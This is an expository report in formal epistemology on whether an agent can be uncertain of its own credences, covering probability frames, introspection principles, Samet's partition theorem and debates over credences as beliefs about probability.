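# Introspection about probabilistic belief: does an agent know its own probabilities?

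## What does it mean to assign a probability to one's own probability?

An agent that believes things to a degree may be uncertain what its own degrees of belief are. Suppose a forecaster thinks rain tomorrow is 70 per cent likely. If you ask how confident she is that 70 per cent is her real opinion, she may say "completely", or she may say that it is probably 70, though lately she has been betting as if it were 60. In giving the second answer, she assigns a probability to one of her own probabilities. Much of the literature in epistemology and logic is about whether an ideally rational agent could be uncertain in this way, and how it should reason if it were.

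A *credence* is a degree of belief. An agent's credence in a sentence φ, written P(φ), is a number from 0 to 1, and an agent's credences obey the laws of probability, so P(φ) and P(not-φ), for instance, add up to 1. Philosophers disagree about what makes someone's credence 0.7 and not 0.6. Roush (2016), in *Knowledge of Our Own Beliefs*, follows the philosopher Frank Ramsey and treats a credence as a disposition to act. Someone with credence 0.7 in rain regards 70 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains. People can easily be wrong about their dispositions, whereas if a credence were a feeling of conviction, it would be hard to see how anyone could have one without being aware of it. Roush's main case is implicit bias, where people who sincerely deny thinking minorities less qualified still favour some résumés over others that differ only in the racial association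 of the name. If belief depends partly on what one will act on, those people have a belief they would deny having.

*Certainty* is credence 1, which does not guarantee truth. Halpern (2013), in *The Relationship Between Knowledge, Belief, and Certainty*, distinguishes it from knowledge. Logicians define knowledge using possible worlds, each a complete way things might be. At any world, the agent's knowledge rules out some worlds and leaves others open. The agent knows φ, written Kφ, if φ is true in every world left open. If the actual world is always among the open ones, whatever the agent knows is true.

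The Finnish logician Jaakko Hintikka introduced this treatment in 1962. A well-known drawback is that it assumes an agent knows every logical consequence of what it knows. In *Very Improbable Knowing*, Williamson (2013) accepts this idealisation as harmless for questions about introspection, because "bad logic cannot compensate for bad eyesight". If an agent with perfect logic can still fail to know its own state of mind, an agent with worse logic is unlikely to do better.

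A *nested probability statement* puts one probability inside another, as in P(P(φ) = 0.7) = 0.9. In Halpern's example, a weatherman announces that rain is likely, but he has been unreliable in the past, so a listener assigns a probability of less than 1/3 to the statement that the probability of rain is at least 1/2. This is easy to understand because the inner probability is the weatherman's and the outer one is the listener's. Uncertainty about how a die is loaded is also easy to understand, because the inner probability is a physical tendency of the die. This section concerns the hard case, in which both probabilities belong to the same agent at the same moment.

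### Attaching beliefs to worlds

Textbook probability theory has no obvious way to assign a probability to one's own probability. In the standard model, developed by Andrei Kolmogorov, probabilities are assigned to events, which are subsets of a set of possible outcomes. Samet (1997) points out in *On the Triviality of High-Order Probabilistic Beliefs* that beliefs in this model are about events, but a belief cannot sensibly be treated as an event itself.

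Saul Kripke and John Harsanyi found a way around this problem in the 1960s. Kripke, a logician, wanted a semantics for modal logic, which studies operators such as "necessarily" and "the agent believes that". Harsanyi, an economist, wanted to analyse games in which players are unsure what the others believe. Samet observes that both had the idea of attaching a state of belief to every world. Kripke attached the set of worlds accessible from that world, while Harsanyi attached a probability measure for each player. Once every world has beliefs attached, "the agent believes φ to degree 0.7" picks out the set of worlds whose attached beliefs give φ the value 0.7. That set is an event, so it can have a probability too.

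Halpern calls a set of worlds, each assigned a probability function over that set, a *probability frame*. If P_w is the function at world w, then P(φ) = 0.7 is true at w just when P_w(φ) = 0.7. The agent's credence at w in the statement "P(φ) = 0.7" is the probability that P_w gives to the set of worlds where that statement is true. If every world has the same function, the agent can be unsure about the weather but not about its own credences. It can be unsure about its credences only if it gives positive probability to worlds where the function differs from the one it actually has.

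Deeper nesting requires nothing extra. Williamson compares it to f(f(x)), which has a meaning once we define the function f.

### Three worlds

Williamson's smallest example will serve throughout. There are three worlds in a row, x, y and z, with equal prior weight of 1/3 each. At every world the agent's knowledge leaves open that world and its immediate neighbours, and nothing else. At either end, then, the agent knows only that it is not at the opposite end, and in the middle it knows nothing about where it is. (Williamson argues that limited eyesight gives real cases this shape.)

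The probability of a proposition at a world is the fraction of the worlds left open there in which the proposition is true. Strictly, these are *evidential* probabilities, which measure how strongly the agent's evidence supports a proposition. They are also the agent's credences if it believes exactly as strongly as its evidence warrants, and the example assumes that it does. Let p be the proposition "x or y", which is true at x and y and false at z.

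| World | Worlds left open | P(p) | Credence in "P(p) = 1" |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | x, y | 1 | 1/2 |
| y | x, y, z | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| z | y, z | 1/2 | 0 |

At x, p is true in both open worlds, so P(p) = 1. At y, p is true in two of the three open worlds, so P(p) = 2/3. At z, the open worlds are y and z, and p is true only at y, so P(p) = 1/2.

The last column gives the agent's probability for the statement "My probability for p is 1," which is true only at x. An agent at x considers x and y possible and assigns each probability 1/2. At y, its probability for p would be 2/3, so the agent at x is certain of p but assigns only 1/2 to being certain of it.

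Likewise, the agent knows p at x and only at x. Since y is open at x, the agent at x does not know that it knows p. This violates the *KK principle*, which holds that whoever knows something knows that they know it. Williamson then replaces y with many copies of itself, all open at x. With enough copies, the probability at x that the agent knows p falls from 1/2 to as close to 0 as one likes, even though the agent still knows p at x.

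### Three introspection principles

Three principles describe an agent with perfect access to its own credences. In them, φ is any sentence and r is any number from 0 to 1.

*Positive introspection*: if P(φ) = r, then P(P(φ) = r) = 1. An agent that has a credence is certain that it has it.

*Negative introspection*: if P(φ) ≠ r, then P(P(φ) ≠ r) = 1. An agent that lacks a credence is certain that it lacks it.

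*Converse introspection*: if P(P(φ) = r) = 1, then P(φ) = r. An agent that is certain of having a credence does have it.

The positive and negative principles resemble two older principles in the logic of yes-or-no belief: if one believes φ, one believes that one believes it, and if one does not believe φ, one believes that one does not. Samet calls the probabilistic positive principle "triviality", because beliefs about beliefs are trivial to specify once the beliefs about everything else are fixed. Roush calls the converse principle "Accuracy".

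In the three-world example, positive introspection fails at every world. At y, the agent's credence in p is 2/3, but it assigns a probability of only 1/3 to having that credence. At z, its credence in p is 1/2, and it assigns a probability of 1/2 to having that credence. Negative introspection also fails, though not for every value. At z, the agent is correctly certain that its credence in p is not 1. But at x, where its credence in p is not 2/3, it assigns a probability of only 1/2 to this.

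Converse introspection still holds in the example. At every world, the agent gives that world some probability, so it is never certain of anything false, including about its own credences. The principle can fail only if the agent rules out the world it is in. Two worlds are enough to show this. Suppose that at world a the agent gives all its probability to world b, and that at b it divides its probability evenly between a and b. Let φ be "the actual world is b". At a, the agent's credence in φ is 1. But it is also certain that it is at b, where its credence in φ would be 1/2, so it is wrongly certain that its credence is 1/2.

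Many people find failures of positive introspection harder to accept than this odd two-world case. Samet reports that some epistemic logicians take the positive principle to be part of what "belief" means. Samet calls giving it up in the probabilistic case "even more bizarre", because an agent unsure of its own credence in φ must give positive probability to having a credence that it does not have. In a frame, the agent's real credence is the one given by the function attached to the actual world. On Roush's view of credence, it would be the one that matches how the agent is actually disposed to act. Neither account requires the agent to be able to tell which credence is its own.

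### Are nested probabilities meaningless?

Roush notes that many founders of the subjective theory of probability, on which probabilities are someone's degrees of belief, opposed assigning probabilities to probabilities at all. One reason was the view, held by the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, that probabilistic reasoning is always subjective and "merely stems from our being uncertain about something" (from a 1974 preface, quoted in Bayesian Spectacles' *Probability Does Not Exist (Part III)*). Read strictly, this view seems to leave nothing for a second probability to be about. If "the probability of rain is 0.7" expresses uncertainty and describes no fact, it cannot be true or false, so it makes no sense to ask how likely it is to be true.

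*Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?* (Pearl, 2013) describes the worry that a probability of a probability has no clear meaning, then answers it. No observation can confirm that the probability of rain was 0.7, because once someone has looked, the probability is 0 or 1. Treating the number as a description of a state of mind does not obviously help. A person has only one state of certainty about rain at a time, and it is unclear what a state of certainty about that state would be.

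Pearl replies that "P(A) = p" reports the outcome of the mental procedure by which somebody assesses A. That outcome is a private event, and events can have probabilities. The philosopher Brian Skyrms addressed what could count as evidence for such a probability. If a person's bets on rain reveal her credence in rain, then her bets on how she would bet reveal her credence about that credence. But she could cheat by making a side bet that she will price rain at 0.7, then pricing it at 0.7 just to collect. Skyrms's remedy, as Roush recounts it, is to make the stakes on rain large and the stakes on the side bet small, so that misstating her credence in rain costs her more than the side bet pays.

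This seems to me-proof enough against the charge of meaninglessness.

It is a fact about a person that they have a certain credence, even if de Finetti is right that probability is not a feature of the weather. A probability assigned to that credence is about this fact, which answers the charge that nested probabilities are meaningless.

De Finetti himself later proposed a reading of uncertain probabilities, which Pearl adopts. Suppose a disreputable gambler hands you a coin. You give 0.8 to its being fair, 0.1 to its landing heads with probability 0.6, and 0.1 to its landing heads with probability 0.4. Your credence in heads is 0.5, but learning that the coin was biased could move it to 0.6 or 0.4. The spread of values your credence might take once you learned which case was true measures how unsure you are of the 0.5. *The Random Conditional Distribution for Higher-Order Probabilistic Inference*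 (2019) generalizes this in modern terms, treating higher-order probabilities as conditional expectations that derive entirely from the original model. This reading explains "I'm not sure about that 0.5", but it doesn't cover the agent at x, who is unsure what its credence is now, before learning anything.

The American statistician Leonard Savage objected to second-order probabilities on different grounds, though he was tempted to use them to express the fact that people feel "sure" of some probabilities and "unsure" of others. Savage (1972) argues in *Foundations of Statistics* that an agent who spreads probability over several candidate values for the probability of B can take their weighted mean and use this "composite" probability as its single probability for B. He also feared an endless hierarchy of probabilities of probabilities, which would be very hard to interpret.

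The hierarchy of higher-order probabilities is the lesser problem. In *A Consistent Set of Infinite-Order Probabilities*, Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2013) prove that an infinite hierarchy is consistent by modelling it with coin-making machines. In a probability frame, one probability function per world determines the probabilities at every level. *On rereading Savage* (2021) remarks that statisticians now commonly think of Bayesian models as hierarchical. This is weaker support for hierarchies of credences than it seems, because the upper levels of such models usually concern unknown quantities, such as the bias of a coin, rather than the statistician's own credences.

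The composite probability is a more serious problem. In *Higher Order Probabilities*, Kyburg (2013) uses it to argue that second-order probabilities add nothing, because one can always combine both levels into a single joint distribution and make the same decisions with it. His argument requires the agent's credence to equal the weighted mean of the candidates, since otherwise a cunning bettor could take the agent's money. This requirement fails at x, where the agent gives probability 1/2 to its credence in p being 1 and 1/2 to its being 2/3, so the mean is 5/6, but its actual credence is 1.

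## If an agent knows that a sentence is probable, is the sentence probable for that agent?

The agent at world x has credence 1 in p but cannot tell whether that credence is 1 or 2/3. It does know that its credence in p is at least 2/3, because only x and y are open at x, and its credence in p is 1 at x and 2/3 at y. Whatever an agent knows is true, so if an agent knows that its own present credence in φ is at least b, then its credence in φ is at least b.

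This argument needs no assumption about how well the agent can introspect. An agent with poor introspection knows less about its credence, because the highest lower bound it can know is the lowest credence it has at any open world. At y, for instance, the agent's credence in p is 2/3, but it knows only that its credence is at least 1/2.

*Reasoning about knowledge and probability* (Fagin and Halpern, 1994) combines knowledge and probability in one formal language. As presented in Pacuit and Sack's *Reasoning with Probabilities*, the language has inequalities between weighted sums of probabilities, such as "twice my probability for rain plus my probability for snow is at least 1", and an operator for what each agent knows. Fagin and Halpern shorten K(P(φ) ≥ b) to Kᵇφ, read as "the agent knows φ with probability at least b".

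The phrase "knows with probability at least" is easy to misread. At z the agent knows p with probability at least 1/2, although p is false there. At x it knows p outright and has credence 1 in it, but it does not know p with probability at least 1, because its credence in p is only 2/3 at y.

### Certainty instead of knowledge

An agent can be certain that a sentence is probable and be wrong, because certainty does not guarantee truth. This is a failure of converse introspection. In the two-world counterexample given earlier, the agent was confused about its credences at both worlds. In a frame with three new worlds, a, b and c, the agent is confused at only one. At a, the agent gives all its probability to b. At b and at c, it divides its probability equally between b and c. Let φ be true only at b.

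| World | Probability of a | Probability of b | Probability of c | P(φ) | Credence in "P(φ) = 1/2" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| b | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| c | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

At b and c, the agent has credence 1/2 in φ and is certain that it does. At a, the agent is certain that it is at b, so it is also certain that its credence in φ is 1/2. But at a its credence in φ is 1.

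The agent can also overestimate its own credence, which bears more directly on the question. Suppose we change the probabilities so that at both b and c the agent gives 0.9 to c and 0.1 to b, and consider the sentence that is true only at c. At a, the agent is certain that its credence in this sentence is 0.9, but its actual credence is 0.

Halpern proves that if every world has the same probability function, the worlds where the agent is certain of something false have total probability 0. In such a frame the false certainties are never about the agent's own credences, since those are the same everywhere. In the frame with worlds a, b and c, the functions differ, but they all give world a probability 0, so the agent doesn't think at any world that it might be making this mistake. The error in the two-world case was worse, because the agent at b gave probability 1/2 to being at a, where it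 would be wrongly certain of its own credence.

Converse introspection holds again if every world assigns itself positive probability, as in the three-world example, because the agent is then never certain of anything false. Halpern shows that in general this condition on frames corresponds to the axiom "if the agent is certain of φ, then φ".

The condition is fairly modest for an agent with finitely many possibilities to consider. If it starts by giving every world some probability and afterwards only conditions on truths, it never gives the actual world probability 0. To end up at a, it must have accepted a falsehood or responded badly to its evidence. The condition is harder to meet with a continuum of possibilities. Someone who spreads her credence evenly over the points where a dart might land gives each point probability 0, including the one where it lands. Her introspection may still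 be perfect, so the condition, though sufficient for converse introspection, is not necessary.

Positive introspection also suffices, as a step in one of Samet's proofs shows. Suppose the agent is certain that P(φ) = r, but its actual credence is s. By positive introspection, it is also certain that P(φ) = s. If r and s differed, the agent would give probability 1 to two incompatible statements, which the laws of probability forbid. So r = s. The reverse entailment fails, as the three-world example shows.

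### Someone else's probability, and chance

When people say "I know that rain is probable", they often mean that a forecaster thinks rain is probable or that the physical chance of rain is high. Knowing this does not by itself make rain probable for the speaker.

An agent can know that a sentence is probable for someone else without its being probable for her, as in Halpern's example of an unreliable weatherman. Suppose the weatherman calls rain likely and a listener has no doubt that he is sincere, so she knows that his credence in rain is at least 1/2. She also knows that it has rained on only one in four of the days when he called rain likely. She may reasonably have a credence of 1/4 in rain.

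To get from the weatherman's probability to her own, the listener needs a principle linking the two. The usual one is P(φ | Q(φ) = r) = r, where P is her probability and Q is the other probability. That is, conditional on Q giving φ the value r, her own probability for φ is r. Halpern notes that Q may be an expert's probability, as in the work of the logician Haim Gaifman, or an objective probability. If Q is the agent's own present credence, the formula becomes Miller's principle. The listener would be foolish to adopt the formula for this weatherman, given his record.

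The link is much more plausible for chance. The philosopher David Lewis named it the *Principal Principle* in 1980. *Belief about Probability* (Buchanan and Dogramaci 2024) states a basic form of it, in which the evidential probability of a proposition, given that its objective probability is n, is n. An agent that follows the principle and is certain that the chance of rain is 0.7 will have credence 0.7 in rain, since conditioning on something already certain changes nothing. If it divides its credence equally between a chance of 0.6 and a chance of 0.8, its credence in rain will be their average, which is again 0.7. More generally, if it is certain that the chance is at least b, its credence will also be at least b, because it is an average of numbers no smaller than b.

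An agent can also follow the principle while knowing that its credence is not the chance. In an example from Buchanan and Dogramaci, someone tosses a fair coin to decide whether the next toss will use a coin with two heads or one with two tails. If the first toss has happened but you haven't seen the result, you know that the chance of heads on the second toss is either 0 or 1, but your credence should be 1/2, the average of the two.

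The inference from known chance to credence has two limits. First, Lewis's principle does not apply to someone who has evidence about the outcome other than evidence about its chance. If you have seen a fair coin land heads, you should be certain of heads, even though you know that the chance of heads was 1/2 when the coin was tossed. Second, the principle is a norm, so people can violate it. Someone may know that the chance of rain is 0.9 and still refuse to bet on rain at even odds. That person is unreasonable, but the description is not contradictory.

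### Known to be probable, or probably known

"Known to be probable" and "probably known" mean different things, but they sound alike, and Fagin and Halpern's reading of Kᵇφ makes them easier to confuse. At x, for example, the agent knows that p has probability at least 2/3, but the probability it assigns to knowing p, P(Kp), is only 1/2.

The gap can be much wider. Suppose an agent holds one ticket in a fair lottery with a million tickets and one winner. It knows that its ticket has a 0.999999 probability of losing. If its knowledge leaves every outcome open, it does not know the ticket will lose, and it would not know this at any of the open worlds. The probability that it knows the ticket will lose is therefore 0.

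If an agent finds it probable that it knows φ, then it also finds φ probable. Knowledge is true, so φ is true in every world where the agent knows φ, and φ must be at least as probable as Kφ. But the agent may not know that φ is probable. It lacks this knowledge if its credence in φ is low in even one world compatible with what it knows, however improbable that world is.

### Is a credence just a belief about probability?

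So far, this report has treated having a credence and believing something about a probability as two states that may or may not match, but some philosophers think they are the same state. Moon and Jackson (2020), in *Credence*, defend the view that to have credence 0.6 in rain just is to believe that rain is 0.6 likely, and that to be confident of rain is to believe that rain is likely. Moon accepts the view, while Jackson does not but thinks that philosophers have dismissed it too quickly. If the view is correct, anyone who knows that φ is probable has a high credence in φ, because knowing involves believing.

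Moon and Jackson mean *epistemic* probability, which is roughly how strongly a person's evidence or knowledge supports something. If they meant the believer's own credence, the account would be circular. A belief about epistemic probability is therefore not a belief about one's own mind, and the view does not make introspection perfect. They allow that you may not know how confident you are that the Lakers will win. They think that you then also will not know how likely you believe a win to be.

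Moon and Jackson argue partly from language. It sounds contradictory to say that Fred is confident it will rain but doesn't believe that rain is likely. They also argue that beliefs about probability can explain bets and serve as inputs to calculations, as credences do. A common objection is that animals have credences without any concept of probability. For example, bees might always try a patch that has nectar nine times in ten before one that has it five times in ten. Moon and Jackson reply that if bees are too simple to have thoughts about likelihood, mechanisms below the level of belief probably explain their behaviour, and we need not attribute degrees of confidence to them.

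A more damaging objection concerns people who know that they cannot tell what their evidence supports. Lennertz (2025), in *Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?*, calls it the Inscrutable Evidence Argument and develops an example from the philosopher Jason Konek. Amy knows that her package has arrived if and only if a certain very large prime, 2^82,589,933 − 1, ends in 1 or 3. Such a prime must end in 1, 3, 7 or 9. Amy hasn't worked out which, so her credence that the package has arrived is 0.5. But she knows that arithmetic settles the digit and that her evidence therefore makes delivery either certain or impossible. She has credence 0.5 and does not believe that the evidential probability is 0.5. (It is 1. The last digits of powers of 2 repeat in the order 2, 4, 8, 6, and this prime ends in 1.)

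Moon and Jackson discuss a similar case and answer that a person's total evidence includes her evidence about how hard the rest is to interpret, and that this total supports 0.5. This is convincing for someone with a confusing pile of medical data, but less so for Amy. Her evidence entails that the package has arrived, and it still does when we add facts about her own ignorance. A function that obeys the laws of probability must therefore still give delivery probability 1. Moon and Jackson can say otherwise because they use a looser notion, on which a false sum can be "possible" until someone has checked it, but this notion does not obey the laws that credences obey in the models above.

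The problem arises even for an agent that makes no errors in logic or arithmetic. At x, the agent has credence 1 in p, but it gives a probability of only 1/2 to the claim that its evidence supports p to degree 1.

Lennertz's reply relies instead on the distinction between believing a claim and *accepting* it. To accept a claim is to take it for granted for some purpose, as an engineer might use Newton's laws while thinking them false. In one of his examples, Zelda keeps getting either $45 or $55 when she works out a tip, so she settles on $50 and divides the bill, knowing that $50 is wrong. He suggests that Amy likewise accepts that delivery is 50 per cent probable without believing it.

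Lennertz leaves open whether this acceptance counts as a credence. If it does, an agent might know that φ is probable and still accept a lower probability for some practical purpose, so the knowledge would no longer guarantee a matching credence. If only beliefs count, the guarantee holds, but Amy has no credence of 0.5 and merely acts as if she did. He leans towards the second option. On Ramsey's account of credence as a disposition to act, that option is wrong about Amy, since she will bet at even odds. It is also unclear why she should accept 0.5 and not 0.3. The natural answer is that she finds "1 or 3" and "7 or 9" equally likely, but this looks like the credence that acceptance was supposed to replace.

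There is also a formal difficulty. Suppose there were a single proposition q that a person believes exactly when her credence in p is 0.7. If q were compatible with p, a rational person could be certain of both, and her credence in p would be 1, not 0.7. If q were compatible with not-p, she could be certain of q and not-p, and her credence in p would be 0, again not 0.7. So q would have to be incompatible with both p and not-p, which makes it a contradiction. In *Credences are Beliefs about Probabilities*, Lennertz (2023) attributes this argument to Mark Schroeder and accepts it. Lennertz replies that the proposition varies with the believer's evidence. When Amy thinks today that delivery is likely, she believes something about today's evidence, and the same words will express a different proposition tomorrow.

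That answer seems right. Tomorrow, Amy may know that delivery was probable on today's evidence, but that will not make it probable for her then. Her relation to today's evidence will be much like a listener's relation to the weatherman's opinion.

Buchanan and Dogramaci also identify credences with beliefs about evidential probability, but they distinguish "φ is probable" from "φ is probable on my evidence". A child can believe that it is noon without ever having heard of time zones, even though the truth of the belief depends on a time zone. Similarly, they think, the truth of "rain is likely" depends on a body of evidence that isn't part of the thought, and whoever assesses the thought should use her own evidence. On this view, to believe that φ is probable is to have a high credence in φ, but a person can believe that her evidence makes φ probable while having a low credence in φ. That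 is usually irrational, but they allow that it may be reasonable for someone who cannot tell exactly what her evidence is.

In *Are credences beliefs about probability?*, Schwarz thinks that this still ties credence too closely to evidence. A person could bet heavily on φ and say she is confident of it, while judging that φ is improbable on all the relevant evidence. She may be irrational, but the description makes sense, so a high credence cannot just be a belief about evidential support. Schwarz thinks the view could be repaired if "φ is probable" were true or false relative to a probability function, with no mention of evidence. He is willing to grant that believing φ to be probable would then coincide with having a high credence in φ. But he doubts that we could explain what such a belief is without using the concept of credence.

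I find Schwarz's case against the reduction persuasive, but it does not show that the ordinary sentence "she thinks rain is likely" reports anything other than a high credence.

### Knowing a probabilistic content

In *Probabilistic Knowledge* (2018), the philosopher Sarah Moss argues that a credence can itself be knowledge. MacFarlane (2019), in *On Probabilistic Knowledge*, explains that for Moss, believing that snow is likely is having a high credence in snow. Moss represents the content of this belief as the set of all probability spaces in which snow is highly probable, not as a proposition about chances, evidence or anyone's state of mind.

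On Moss's view, anyone who knows that φ is probable must have a high credence in φ, because that credence constitutes the knowledge. But someone can have a high credence in φ without knowing that φ is probable. Suppose that 60 per cent of the people at a rodeo climbed the fence to avoid paying, and the organisers have no other information about a spectator called Elwood. They are justified in having credence 0.6 that he climbed it, but Moss denies that they *know* he is 0.6 likely to have done so, because they cannot rule out that he is an exception to the statistics.

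A credence that amounts to knowledge is different from K(P(φ) ≥ b), which is knowledge that one's credence in φ is at least b. The organisers may know that their credence is 0.6, although on Moss's view the credence is not knowledge. Someone whose high credence in snow does amount to knowledge may never have thought about her own credences.

Moss has to explain how a credence can be true, because only what is true can be known. Suppose you have tossed a fair coin and not looked. You seem to know that it is 0.5 likely to have landed heads. But it landed either heads or tails. If it landed heads, it is not 0.5 likely to have landed heads, and the same is true if it landed tails. So it appears to be false that the coin is 0.5 likely to have landed heads, in which case you cannot know it.

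Moss replies that the argument relies on an ambiguity in its first premise. You are certain that the coin landed heads or tails. But the conclusion follows only if you are either certain that it landed heads or certain that it landed tails, and you are neither.

MacFarlane accepts this diagnosis but says it leaves another problem unsolved. When you look at the coin, you will become certain of one result, and it seems obvious that you will then know it. But if you now know that heads is 0.5 likely, and knowledge is always true, you must now say that your later certainty will be mistaken. He admits that his own relativist view faces a similar problem. But on that view, whether such a belief is true depends on the information of whoever assesses it, so he can add that your later certainty, though false relative to what you know now, will be true relative to what you know then. Moss does not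 adopt this relativism in her book.

*On What Probabilistic Knowledge Could Not Be*, an unfinished critical note, holds that credences are more or less accurate, as forecasts are, rather than true or false. On a logarithmic score, a forecast that gives an event probability 0.1 incurs a penalty of about 3.3 bits if the event happens and 0.15 bits if it doesn't, but neither score makes the forecast true or false. If this view is right, no credence short of certainty is knowledge, and an agent that knows φ to be probable must know a proposition about some probability, whether its own or another.

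## When does having a probability bring certainty of having it?

In a frame with finitely many worlds, an agent at world w is certain of all its own credences exactly when it gives total probability 1 to the worlds where its probability function is the same as at w. If it gives positive probability to a world where the function is different, the two functions give some sentence different values, and the agent is not certain of its own credence in that sentence.

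Suppose a forecaster always reads her barometer correctly. The pressure may be low or high, and it may rain or stay dry, so there are four possible worlds. When the pressure is low, she gives probability 0.7 to low pressure with rain and 0.3 to low pressure without rain. When the pressure is high, she gives 0.2 to high pressure with rain and 0.8 to high pressure without rain. At every world she is unsure whether it will rain, but she is certain of her credence in rain because it depends only on the pressure, which she knows.

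Now suppose she trusts her reading a little less. At the low-pressure worlds she gives probability 0.1 to high pressure, and the ratio of rain to dry weather within each pressure level is the same as before. Her credence in rain at the low-pressure worlds is then 0.65 (0.9 × 0.7 plus 0.1 × 0.2). But she is only 0.9 confident that it is 0.65, because she gives the other 0.1 to the high-pressure worlds, where it would be 0.2.

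### Positive introspection implies negative introspection

Samet proves that an agent with positive introspection also has negative introspection. If the agent's credence in φ is not r, it is some other number q. By positive introspection, the agent is certain that P(φ) = q, and so is also certain that P(φ) ≠ r.

The proof deals with one world and one sentence at a time, so an agent that is certain of its credence in rain but not of its credence in snow still has negative introspection about rain. In a finite frame the reverse implication also holds, because the agent's credence in φ takes only finitely many values across the frame. If the agent is certain that each wrong value is wrong, it is also certain of the right one.

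When credences can take a continuum of values, negative introspection need not imply positive introspection. Suppose an agent thinks its credence in φ might be anything from 0 to 1 and spreads its probability evenly over these values. Each exact value then has probability 0, so for every number r the agent is certain that its credence is not r. It therefore has negative introspection about φ but not positive introspection, and its certainty is false only when r is its actual credence.

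Yes-or-no belief works differently. In possible-worlds models, an agent believes φ at a world if φ is true at every world the agent leaves open there. *Are the Players in an Interactive Belief Model Meta-certain of the Model* (Fukuda 2021) explains that positive introspection about such beliefs holds exactly when the relation between worlds is transitive, meaning that if v is open at w, then everything open at v is also open at w. Negative introspection holds exactly when the relation is Euclidean, meaning that if v is open at w, then everything open at w is also open at v. A relation can have either property without the other.

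An agent can have positive introspection without negative introspection. Suppose Ann hears an alarm whenever it rings but concludes nothing from its silence. If it rings, she leaves open only the world where it is ringing. If it is silent, she leaves both worlds open. Anything she believes in the silent world is true in both worlds, so she believes it in both, and positive introspection holds. But negative introspection fails in the silent world. She does not believe there that the alarm is ringing, yet she does not believe that she lacks this belief, because she leaves open the ringing world, where she has it.

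If certainty counts as belief, the frame with worlds a, b and c, where the agent at a was certain that it was at b, satisfies negative introspection but not positive introspection. At a, the agent believes that it is at b, but it also believes that it does not believe this, because at b it would divide its probability between b and c. Yet at all three worlds, whenever the agent does not believe something, it believes that it does not believe it.

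Suppose Ann has credences as well. In the silent world she gives 1/2 to each world, and in the ringing world she is certain that the alarm is ringing. She still has positive introspection about her certainties. But in the silent world her credence that the alarm is ringing is 1/2, and she gives only 1/2 to having that credence, so positive introspection doesn't hold for all her credences. Samet's proof needs it to hold for all credences, because an agent that isn't certain of φ has some lower credence in φ, and the proof applies positive introspection to that credence. With yes-or-no belief, an agent that doesn't believe φ need not have any other belief for the principle to apply to.

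### Cells of worlds with the same credences

The forecaster's four worlds fall into two cells, one for low pressure and one for high. She has the same probability function at every world in a cell, and that function gives the cell probability 1. Samet calls a frame with this structure a *partition model* and proves that positive introspection holds throughout a finite frame if and only if the frame is a partition model.

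For one half of the proof, suppose the frame is a partition model and the agent's credence in φ at w is r. Every world in w's cell has the same probability function, so P(φ) = r is true throughout the cell. The agent gives the cell probability 1, so it is certain that P(φ) = r.

For the other half, suppose positive introspection holds everywhere, and sort the worlds into cells so that two worlds are in the same cell if and only if they have the same probability function. We must show that the agent at any world w gives w's cell probability 1. The function of any other cell differs from the function at w, so the two give different values to some set of worlds. Let φ be a sentence true at exactly those worlds, and let r be the agent's credence in φ at w. By positive introspection, the agent at w is certain that P(φ) = r. But this is false throughout the other cell, so the agent gives that cell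 probability 0. The same is true of every other cell, and there are finitely many of them, so their total probability is 0 and w's cell has probability 1.

The proof assumes that for every set of worlds, the language has a sentence true at exactly those worlds. Samet ensures this by assuming that no two worlds agree on every sentence, and remarks that the results hold without the assumption. In infinite frames, the set of worlds where the agent has a given probability function may not be an event, and so may have no probability. According to *On the Consistency among Prior, Posteriors, and Information Sets* (Fukuda 2019), a similar equivalence holds in infinite frames if a countable collection of events generates all the others and the agent's probabilities are countably additive.

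The theorem makes failures of positive introspection easy to find, as in the three-world example with x, y and z. In that example, the agent has a different probability function at each world, so each world is a cell by itself. Positive introspection would require the agent to be certain at every world which world it is in, but the agent never gives that world a probability above 1/2.

An agent in a partition model can still be certain of something false. Suppose the forecaster's low-pressure cell also contains a world where it snows, and she gives that world probability 0. If it does snow, she is wrongly certain that it won't. She is still right about all her credences, including her credence of 0 in snow.

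### Being certain that a credence is at least p

People usually report their confidence as a rough bound, such as "at least 90 per cent". Logicians also tend to build their languages from statements of the form P(φ) ≥ r. One advantage, which Samet mentions, is that r need only range over the rational numbers, so the language has countably many symbols.

In such a language, the natural form of positive introspection is that if P(φ) ≥ r, then the agent is certain that P(φ) ≥ r. This is equivalent to the exact principle for an agent whose credences obey the laws of probability, even though it seems to allow an agent with credence 0.7 in rain to suspect that its credence is really 0.9.

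Suppose P(φ) = p. By the "at least" principle, the agent is certain that P(φ) ≥ p. The agent's credence in not-φ is 1 − p, so by the same principle the agent is also certain that P(not-φ) ≥ 1 − p. The credences in φ and not-φ add up to 1 at every world, so P(φ) ≤ p wherever P(not-φ) ≥ 1 − p. The agent is therefore certain that P(φ) = p. Conversely, an agent that is certain that P(φ) = p is certain that P(φ) ≥ r for every r up to p.

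The principle has to be applied to both the proposition and its negation. In the silent world, Ann's credence that the alarm is ringing is 1/2, and in the ringing world it is 1. So in the silent world she is certain that this credence is at least 1/2, as the principle requires, but unsure whether it is 1/2 or 1. The principle fails for the negation because her credence that the alarm is silent is 1/2 in the silent world and 0 in the ringing world, so in the silent world she is not certain that this credence is at least 1/2.

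The derivation relies on *additivity*, the law that the probability of either of two incompatible sentences being true is the sum of their probabilities. Some theories of evidence drop this law. In the one Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed, a degree of belief measures how far the evidence supports a sentence, and evidence may support neither φ nor not-φ. Ann could then have degree of belief 0 in "the alarm is ringing", 0 in "the alarm is silent", and 1 in "the alarm is ringing or silent".

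If Ann has these degrees in the silent world, and is certain in the ringing world that the alarm is ringing, the "at least" principle holds. This is because in the silent world she has degrees of belief above 0 only in propositions true in both worlds, and she believes those to degree 1 in either world. But negative introspection fails, because in the silent world she isn't certain that the alarm is ringing, and her degree of belief that she isn't certain of it is 0.

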